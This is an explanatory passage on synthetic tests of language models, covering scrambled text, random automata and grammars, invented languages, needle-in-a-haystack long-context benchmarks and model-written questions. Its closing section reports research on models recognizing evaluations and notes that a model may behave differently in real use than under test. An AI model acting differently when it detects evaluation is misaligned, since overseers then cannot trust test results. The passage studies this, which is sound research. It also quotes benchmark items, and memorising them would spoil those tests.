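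One reason is that a shuffle leaves some neighbors together by chance. In a completely random order of *n* words, any given pair of neighbors stays together in the same order with probability 1/*n*, which is 1/5 for a five-word sentence and 1/25 for a 25-word sentence.

Another is sentence length. "Thank" is common in short, formulaic sentences, so the words in a sentence help predict where it ends. To test this, Ravishankar and colleagues shuffled words across the entire corpus while keeping each sentence's length, and the pattern disappeared. They then drew words at random from two lists, one for short sentences and one for long ones, and part of the pattern returned even though this text had never had any word order.

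They also trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal vectors which of two words came first in a natural sentence. With 10,000 training examples, it was right 80.4 percent of the time for the model trained on natural text, 71.8 percent for the model trained on scrambled text and 50.2 percent for a model with no information about position. This shows that the model trained on scrambled text kept track of where words were, but not that it knew which order English prefers, because the classifier's sentences were already in the right order.

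How much word order matters also depends on the task. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", only the order shows who explained and who listened. On a set of such sentences, accuracy fell from 73.5 percent after training on natural sentences to 62.9 percent after training on scrambled ones, about the same as for the model without positions. On a task that involves choosing a plausible cause or effect, it fell only from 61.6 to 59.7 percent. The average loss in the original study was small partly because of the benchmarks it used.

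A model can also repair a shuffle by using what it has learned about language. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) used a language model to predict the most likely order of a scrambled sentence's words before another model did the task, which recovered most or all of the lost accuracy. This repair fails when the true order is unlikely. For example, a scrambled "man bites dog" would probably be restored as "dog bites man", which contains the same words. Sinha and colleagues similarly argue that syntax concerns the actual order, not the most likely one. It is still uncertain which of these explanations matters most. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) retested the scrambled models on word analogies, found only slight differences between most of them, and noted that few studies had validated the proposed explanations.

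### Languages drawn at random

Scrambled English is still made of English words, so a model can use what it knows about them. An artificial language built from three meaningless letters prevents this. In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) generated such languages from three-state automata.

An automaton of this kind is a machine that is always in one of three states. Each letter it reads moves it to a state that depends only on the letter and the current state. It accepts a string if the last letter leaves it in one of certain states, and its language is the set of strings it accepts. In one example, *a* stands for 0, *b* for 1 and *c* for 2, and the state is the remainder when the sum so far is divided by 3. The machine accepts strings whose sum is divisible by 3.

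| String | States, starting from 0 | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| a a | 0, 0 | Yes |
| b c | 1, 0 | Yes |
| c a b | 2, 2, 0 | Yes |
| a b | 0, 1 | No |
| c c | 2, 1 | No |

In the first task, a model was given 30 accepted strings of ten letters and the beginning of a new one, which it had to complete. In the second, it was given a single string of 30 letters, each followed by a 1 if the machine would accept the string up to that point and a 0 if it would not. The last label was missing, and the model had to supply it. The prompts did not mention automata.

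For comparison, the researchers wrote programs that count *n*-grams, sequences of *n* characters. To predict a label, a 5-gram program finds where the last four characters occurred earlier in the string and gives whatever followed them most often. If those four never occurred earlier, it uses the last three. Where the researchers prompted a model both with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning, the table gives the better result.

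| Method | Completing a string (%) | Predicting the last label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every three-state automaton | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| 6-gram counting | 91.7 | 93.5 |
| 4-gram counting | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.8 | 86.9 |
| o3-mini | 81.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5 | 77.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5 | 88.7 |
| Random letters, or always the same label | 53.3 | 68.9 |

All the language models did worse than 4-gram counting on both tasks. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers trained on strings from automata learned new automata better than *n*-gram programs did, so the transformer architecture is not the obstacle. They conclude that large language models have learned individual languages but no general theory of language.

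Another of their results suggests a less sweeping conclusion. When the prompt explained that the labels came from a three-state automaton, GPT-5's accuracy on them rose from 83.6 to 96.7 percent, as good as trying every automaton. GPT-5 could evidently carry out the inference but had not identified what kind of rule to look for. The counting programs didn't need to, because their programmers had already decided that only the last few characters mattered. String completion was harder. GPT-5's best result with an explanation was 87.5 percent, close to 4-gram counting, and came from a prompt that described the automaton as a house with three rooms. These GPT-5 scores come from only 30 automata each, and newer models may do better.

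Counting works for only part of the remainder example. The letter *a* never changes the label, and a *b* or *c* after a 1 always gives a 0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 93.5 percent of these cases right, and they make up five-ninths of the total. In the rest, the last label is 0 and the machine could be in either of two states, so the model has to infer the state from earlier letters. Claude got 43.8 percent of these right, no better than a coin toss, while the 6-gram program got 60.7 percent. Claude was given the house version of the prompt, and none of the 60 explanations the researchers read described a rule about a sum.

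### What random sampling buys

Puzzle designers tend to choose rules that seem interesting, such as requiring an even number of *a*'s. These rules are also the most likely to appear in textbooks and training data, and designers who expect models to fail may unconsciously choose rules that make them fail. If a program draws the rules at random from a fully defined set, the average score reflects performance across the whole set rather than the designer's choices.

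Drawing a rule at random does not ensure that it is new. There are only 78,786 automata of the kind Gupta and colleagues used, few enough that some of their languages may well be in the training data. The researchers also chose which automata could be drawn, limiting them to three states and three letters and discarding those that accepted every string or none.

Deciding whether a string belongs to an arbitrary three-state language has little practical use. Inferring an undocumented file format or labeling scheme from examples is a similar task that is useful, but real formats are rarely arbitrary and usually resemble others. A model could therefore do poorly on an average random language and well on nearly all the languages people use. The scores are better evidence of how models learn from unfamiliar examples than of how useful the models are.

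### Grammars written out in the prompt

Researchers can also give a model the rules directly, which removes the need to guess what kind of rule to look for. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) randomly generates context-free grammars, a richer class that can describe nested structures like those in sentences and computer programs. Researchers have used generated grammars to study memorization during training, but here the grammar is in the prompt, and the model has to decide whether the grammar can produce a given string.

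In one small grammar, the starting symbol S becomes A B, then A becomes C D and B becomes E F. Four more rules turn C, D, E and F into t43, t51, t66 and t72. The grammar therefore produces only t43 t51 t66 t72. It cannot produce the same symbols with the first two swapped. The benchmark has 200 grammars, each with up to 500 rules that replace one symbol with two, and strings of up to 50 symbols. Guessing would be right half the time.

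Overall, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was right 70.4 percent of the time, GPT-4.1 mini 63.4 percent, o4-mini 59.2 percent and GPT-4.1 53.9 percent. Three small open models were at chance. Several models did well on small grammars, but accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rules. Near 500 rules, every model was at chance or below. Accuracy also dropped quickly as strings got longer, most steeply between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model. The tests date from April and May 2025, so the exact limits are probably out of date.

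Some decline is to be expected. The time that standard methods take is proportional to

*G* × *ℓ*³

where *G* is the number of rules and *ℓ* the length of the string. A string of 20 symbols thus takes 64 times as much work as one of five. A model that kept applying the right method would write more and more as strings grew longer, until it ran out of room.

Instead, the length of the models' reasoning peaked on fairly short strings, at around a tenth of the limit, and then declined. Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models as either applying the rules or guessing from superficial features. As strings grew longer, the models shifted from applying the rules to guessing, at about the length where their reasoning began to get shorter. One model correctly rejected a string, but its reason was that the string lacked a symbol that wasn't in the grammar.

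OpenAI does not release the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, so their change of strategy is inferred from the number of tokens they use. A clever shortcut would also reduce that number, but accuracy would not fall towards chance. Shojaee and colleagues similarly found that reasoning models wrote less when puzzles became too large. Such failures are weak evidence about whether a model has learned the algorithm. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, correctly derived a five-symbol string by applying one rule to its own output three times, so it had a workable method but stopped using it when the task required more work.

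Models that could handle longer strings also tended to score higher on tests of science questions and instruction following, which is some evidence that the benchmark is relevant to other tasks. With so few models, though, this may just mean that stronger models are better at most things. Petty and colleagues acknowledge that the models have probably read about this type of problem. Success would therefore show that a model can apply a known method to a new grammar, not that it can invent a method.

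### Invented-language puzzles and the "stochastic parrot"

The symbols in *RELIC* mean nothing. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (September 2026), Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues described invented languages in ordinary English and asked models to write in them without examples. A "stochastic parrot", a phrase from 2021, is a system that strings words together without regard to meaning. The study tests a strong version of this idea, that superficial patterns such as which tokens tend to occur together can explain everything a model writes. The researchers designed the languages so that correct answers would be very unlikely according to such patterns.

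The study tested GPT-4o, an OLMo model, a Llama model without instruction training, and a Qwen model with and without written reasoning, and collected 50 outputs per model for each language. Searches of eight large training corpora for 19 strings from the prompts and answers found only one of them, in unrelated contexts. The models are therefore unlikely to have recalled the answers from training, although GPT-4o's training data is not public.

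The best control measures how often stories use letter pairs that are rare in English. The first prompt was for an ordinary story. The second listed the rare pairs but was still for a story in ordinary English. The third was for a story in a new language, with the same list presented as its building blocks. For each prompt, the table shows the median share of a story's letter pairs that were on the list.

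| Model | Ordinary prompt | Pairs listed, English requested | Pairs listed, new language requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |

The last two columns differ because of the instruction, so the models were not just echoing unusual material in the prompt. But the task requires little more than copying from a list when told to, and training data contains many requests to use certain words, followed by texts that use them.

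Two other tasks are more demanding. In one, every sentence needed a second, irrelevant verb with a special ending. All the models produced such verbs, and the two verbs were less alike in meaning when the prompt stressed that they should be unrelated. In the other, the models translated sentences by following rules for vocabulary, word endings and word order. Some outputs matched the answer key exactly, even in a version where the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. Zimmerman and colleagues also use a much weaker standard, which counts outputs that were closer to the key than random strings were.

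The exact translations are strong evidence against the view the study set out to test. A model cannot produce them by copying the prompt or choosing tokens that usually occur together, so it must have applied the stated rules to new material. The evidence is weaker for models trained only to predict text. The study included one such model, Llama, which used barely more rare pairs when asked for the new language than when asked for English, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

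The result is also consistent with a milder dependence on training text. Puzzles and textbooks often explain a code or a grammar and then apply it, so a model may have learned a procedure that works only for familiar kinds of rules, as GPT-4 apparently had with ciphers. A few hand-designed languages cannot show how far that procedure extends. Generating translation rules at random, as *RELIC* does with grammars, would test this better.

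## Facts planted in long documents

Most of the experiments so far rely on argument, not measurement, to connect synthetic scores to performance on natural tasks. The evidence for long documents is more direct, because researchers have given dozens of models both synthetic and realistic tasks and compared the scores.

The best-known synthetic task is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which the developer Greg Kamradt published in 2023. Kamradt inserted an unrelated sentence into a long text made of essays. The sentence said that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day, and he then asked the model for the best thing to do there. A tester can move the sentence (the needle) and lengthen the text (the haystack) to find the positions and lengths at which a model misses it. The test is easy to score and the text can be as long as the tester likes, whereas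 book-length documents with good questions about them are much scarcer.

### Needles, chains and word counts

A model cannot guess a random number the way it might guess that people like sandwiches in parks. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) therefore makes each planted fact, or needle, a key and a value, such as the word "plum" and the number 4817. Its 13 tasks include some that require more than finding one needle.

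| Type of task | What the text contains | What the model must give |
|---|---|---|
| Single needle (3 tasks) | One key and its value in a long filler text | The value |
| Multiple keys (3) | The right key among other keys, which in two versions fill the whole text | The value for one key |
| Multiple values (1) | Four values for the same key | All four |
| Multiple queries (1) | Several keys, each with a value | The values for four keys |
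| Variable tracking (1) | Chains of assignments scattered through filler | Every variable with a certain value |
| Word counting (2) | A long list of words | The most frequent words |
| Question answering (2) | Many passages, few of them relevant | The answer to an ordinary question |

In a small example of variable tracking, the assignments X1 = 12345, Y1 = 54321, X2 = X1, Y2 = Y1, X3 = X2 and Y3 = Y2 appear at different places in the text. The model has to list all the variables with the value 12345, which are X1, X2 and X3. Searching for the number finds only X1, so the model has to search again to find X2 and once more to find X3.

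The single-needle task needs much less. The question repeats the key, so the copying rule of induction heads is enough.

### Comparing scores on synthetic and realistic tasks

In *HELMET*, Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested 59 models on texts of 8K to 128K tokens, where K stands for 1,024. The benchmark has 21 datasets in seven categories. One category consists of four synthetic recall tasks, three from RULER and one that requires looking up random identifiers in a long list. The other six are closer to real uses:

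- answering questions from passages that a search system has retrieved, known as retrieval-augmented generation
- answering questions with citations
- ranking passages by relevance
- learning to classify sentences from many examples
- answering questions about novels and scripts
- summarizing novels and legal cases

Even these tasks are partly artificial. Some of the novels have replaced names, and the classification examples have arbitrary numbers as labels, so that the model has to use the text it is given.

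The table shows five of the models at 128K tokens, with scores out of 100.

| Model | Original needle test | Four harder recall tasks | Questions on retrieved passages | Ranking passages | Answers with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 100.0 | 99.9 | 70.2 | 50.0 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2 | 91.0 | 71.1 | 59.7 | 43.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0 | 95.2 | 59.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
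| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 90.7 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 7.5 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 100.0 | 90.0 | 57.3 | 14.6 | 3.1 |

The needle test is a poor guide for choosing among these models. Four of them have perfect needle scores, even though GPT-4o scores about 15 times as high as Llama-3.1-8B at answering with citations. Gemini 1.5 Pro has by far the lowest needle score but is the best at ranking passages. It scored 91.0 on the harder recall tasks, so it could almost certainly find planted facts, and something else about the original test must have lowered its score.

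To measure agreement across many models, Yen and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, it is

*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's rank on one task and its rank on the other. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones give about 0 and opposite ones give −1. Among the five models above, Llama-3.1-8B is second on the harder recall tasks and last on citations, for a *d* of 3. GPT-4o is first on both, and each of the other three moves by one place. The squares add up to 12, so *ρ* = 1 − 72/120, or 0.4.

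Yen and colleagues measured how well scores on synthetic tasks correlated with scores on realistic ones, using 35 instruction-tuned models at 128K tokens. No synthetic task had an average correlation above 0.8 with the realistic tasks. The original needle test correlated weakly, and RULER's average score had a correlation below 0.85 with every realistic category. Synthetic tasks with distracting material were better predictors, such as the multiple-key tasks in which other needles make up the whole haystack. The multiple-key task predicted less well when irrelevant essays surrounded the keys.

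One reason to add distracting needles is that most models scored either nearly 100 or nearly 0 on the original test. A test can't rank 20 models that all get full marks. Distracting needles spread the scores out. They also make the task more like real searching, where the wrong passages tend to resemble the right one.

Questions about retrieved passages were the best predictors overall. In these tasks, a Wikipedia passage containing the answer sits among other passages that the search system found for the same question but that lack the answer. This is still a kind of needle test, but the needle is natural text and the surrounding passages resemble it. Scores on one of these datasets, HotpotQA, had an almost linear relationship with scores on questions about novels, though this may be partly because both involve answering questions.

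These correlations may be lower for new models, because Yen and colleagues picked their four recall tasks partly for correlating well with the realistic ones, then checked the set on the same results. Among the realistic tasks, learning from examples and writing citations both correlated poorly with the other categories, and no single synthetic score could predict abilities that vary separately. The models also ranged from very small ones to the best of their time, which tends to raise correlations because weak models do badly on nearly everything. A test that separates weak models from strong ones may still fail to rank the strong ones correctly.

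### A needle that shares no words with the question

In the San Francisco test, the question repeats words from the needle. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes this overlap. One planted sentence says that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden and find the right sentence without a matching word.

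At 32K tokens, 11 of 13 models scored less than half their short-text scores. GPT-4o was one of the exceptions, but its score still fell from 99.3 to 69.7 percent. Each model is compared with itself on a short text, so not knowing where the opera house is can't explain the drop. The models had been relying on literal matching as a shortcut. Modarressi and colleagues attribute the decline to attention, which has more trouble picking out the relevant sentence in a long text when no words match.

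*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) allows a comparison with a RULER task in two small open models.

| Model and task | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RULER question answering | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, RULER question answering | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 |
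| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 |

As the text grew from 4K to 32K tokens, both models lost about a tenth of their score on the RULER questions. On NoLiMa, Qwen2.5-7B lost about half and Qwen3-4B lost nearly seven-eighths. The paper's method, which adjusts how a model represents positions in the text according to the question, raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score at 4K from 36.7 to 56.5. The adjustment adds no knowledge about Dresden, so a good part of the original difficulty was probably in locating the sentence. Qwen3-4B's score rose less, from 30.6 to 38.0.

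An ordinary needle test may be a fair guide to how well a model handles searches that share words with the target passage, such as a search for a company's name in a contract. It is a poor guide to whether a model will notice a relevant clause that is worded differently from the question. NoLiMa is closer to this second case, but it also uses planted sentences, and a harder synthetic test is not necessarily a better predictor.

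### Recent models

By 2026, the leading models had nearly perfect scores on recall tasks at far greater lengths. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models. At 512K tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored close to the maximum on a set of recall tasks from RULER and HELMET. They differed much more on state tracking (working out the result of a long series of changes) and pattern learning (predicting something new from many past observations). Half of the 12 datasets in *LEAPS* are synthetic, and half come from real material such as code changes, chess games and news.

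One synthetic task describes 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, followed by a series of swaps, each between two cups. The model has to say where the balls on one table end up. Another task describes coins being added to, removed from and swapped between piles. On these tasks and a simulated market, the frontier models at 512K tokens often did no better than a simple guess, such as the number of coins each pile started with. The models were instructed not to use code, which would have made the tasks easy, so the scores are weak evidence of how well an agent would do if it could write a program.

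On the state-tracking tasks, the average lead over other results was as follows, in standard deviations above the mean for all models and lengths.

| Model | 8K | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.45 | 1.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 1.70 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 1.18 | 0.52 |

The three scored almost the same at 8K but clearly differed at 128K, which a saturated recall test could not have revealed. Open models diverged similarly on GraphWalks, another synthetic test, in which a model follows connections through a long list. Between 8K and 128K tokens, Gemma-4-31B's recall score fell only from 100.0 to 99.1, while its GraphWalks score fell from 75.1 to 42.7.

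The *LEAPS* researchers also had to remove a shortcut from their coin task. In the first version, coins were as likely to arrive as to leave, so the piles stayed near their starting sizes and a model could do well by ignoring the whole text. They then gave each pile its own tendency to grow or shrink.

Scores on some of the synthetic tasks did correlate with scores on the real ones. Across 23 models at 96K tokens, scores on predicting simulated rock-paper-scissors players correlated with scores on predicting real chess players' moves and on forecasting real events. Scores on the cup task correlated with almost nothing. Random guessing on that task is right 20 percent of the time, and the average score across all models and lengths was only about 26 percent, so many models must have been close to guessing. The task therefore distinguishes models poorly, as does a needle test that nearly all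 of them pass.

The output limit can also lower scores on *LEAPS*. Several open reasoning models did worse than the base models they were built from, often because they wrote out swap after swap until they ran out of tokens. However, doubling the limit from 16K to 32K tokens brought little further improvement.

### A recall skill that matters in natural text

The evidence so far concerns how well synthetic tests rank finished models. *Zoology*, by Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), used one to explain why models built with gated convolutions predicted natural text somewhat less well than transformers did. Gated convolutions, which some researchers had used in place of attention, combine earlier tokens through learned filters and take less computation on long texts.

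Arora and colleagues trained models of both kinds, with 70 to 360 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection. They then separated out the predictions that require associative recall, which means remembering what followed a token earlier in the same text. A follow-up, *Just read twice* (2024), describes how to find these predictions. The predicted token must complete a pair that already occurred in the text and was too rare in the training data for the model to have memorized.

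Recall accounted for 82 percent of the average gap between the architectures in predicting ordinary text, and there was no gap on the remaining tokens. A synthetic task can isolate this skill with random pairs.

An earlier synthetic recall task was misleading because gated convolutions solved it perfectly. It required only one lookup per sequence, while a natural passage may require many, at unpredictable places. Arora and colleagues measured the problem in natural text, then designed a version of the task with several lookups, which was much harder for the convolutions. Copying this feature of natural text made the synthetic task informative. The result applies only to models that differ in recall, so it can explain few of the remaining differences among the leading models of 2026, nearly all of which recall planted facts perfectly.

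### Ranking models and predicting their scores

Test questions that a language model writes from a document are synthetic in the looser sense, but they are not synthetic probes. *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) compared such questions with human-written ones about the same passages. Majurski and Matuszek drew 100 passages from each of 12 datasets and had several models write multiple-choice questions about them. The models under test then answered both sets of questions without seeing the passages.

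The models ranked in almost the same order on both sets of questions, with a Spearman correlation of 0.91. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the two sets of accuracies follow a straight line, was lower at 0.74. A line fitted to the synthetic scores would therefore account for only about 55 percent (0.74 squared) of the variation in scores on the other set. Models scored slightly higher on the synthetic questions.

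Choosing between two models requires only knowing which is better, but deciding whether a model is good enough to use requires knowing its score on the real task. Even a perfect rank or linear correlation does not guarantee that the synthetic score is close to the real one. Suppose three models score 99, 98 and 97 percent on a synthetic test and 80, 50 and 20 percent on the real task. Both correlations are 1 because the order is the same and the points lie exactly on a line, but the third model's synthetic score is 77 points higher than its real one.

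Fitting the line to models with known scores would correct this in principle, but here each point on the synthetic test corresponds to 30 points on the real task. With 100 synthetic questions, a score of 98 percent has a standard error of about 1.4 points, or about 42 points in the predicted real-task score. Synthetic tests on which models score near the maximum are therefore especially bad at predicting real scores, even when they rank the models correctly.

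*One Thousand and One Pairs*, by Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), tests models on claims about recent novels, written by people who had read the novels. GPT-4 Turbo scored 40.2 percent on this test, compared with 81.2 percent on RULER at 128K tokens. The claims come in pairs, one true and one false, and a model gets credit only if it judges both correctly, so guessing would earn 25 percent. If the model's judgments within a pair were independent, 40.2 percent would correspond to judging about 63 percent of single claims correctly, because 0.634² ≈ 0.402. The scoring rule therefore accounts for some of the gap between the two scores, but a model that judges 63 percent of single claims correctly still understands much less of a novel than its RULER score would suggest.

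Model-written questions do not always preserve the ranking either. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to recreate two reading tests, CondaQA on negation and DROP on quantities. Both include small edits that change the right answer. For example, one passage says a fire destroyed nearly all of a man's possessions but spared a guitar and a car. In the edited version, the guitar burned too, which changes the answer to whether he could still play it.

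After much adjustment of the prompts, 73 percent of the generated CondaQA questions and 89 percent of the DROP questions met the original guidelines. Researchers who compared human and generated edits generally preferred the generated ones, and Gill and colleagues attributed this to the simplicity of the generated edits. But the generated versions were easier for the models and led to a different ranking of them. The difference was greatest when a model had to answer correctly on every version of a passage to get credit.

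Both studies can be right. Majurski and Matuszek's questions mostly concern facts, which larger models tend to recall more of, while Gill and colleagues' questions require careful inference from small changes in wording. Majurski and Matuszek also had a language model rewrite the human questions to make sense without the passage, and in most cases the model wrote the incorrect answer options too. This probably made their two sets of questions more alike than if the human questions had been left unchanged.

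### When a model notices the needle

A planted sentence can be easy to find because it does not fit the text around it. In March 2024, Alex Albert of Anthropic described a needle test of the company's model Claude 3 Opus. The needle was a sentence naming figs, prosciutto and goat cheese as the best pizza topping, and the surrounding documents were about programming languages, startups and careers. Opus answered correctly and wrote that the sentence was so out of place that someone might have inserted it as a joke or to check whether the model was paying attention.

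Karpinska and colleagues make the same criticism of needle tests in general, that a needle unrelated to its surroundings is easier to retrieve. This could partly explain why, in *HELMET*, tests with keys hidden among essays predicted performance on realistic tasks less well than tests with keys hidden among other keys.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. Models judged whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from an evaluation. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83 and people had 0.92, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The models did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats. Some models may have recognized published benchmarks from their training data rather than noticing anything artificial about the text. The models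 were also told to make the judgment, so the result does not show how often they make it unprompted.

An obvious needle probably inflates the score on a test of ability, because the important sentence in a real document does not stand out by changing the subject. In a test of conduct, such as whether a model follows a safety rule, a model that recognizes the test may behave differently in real use. Testers can check for inflated scores by writing a second needle that matches the surrounding document in style and subject. If accuracy falls with the same question and position, the model was relying partly on the first needle's oddness.
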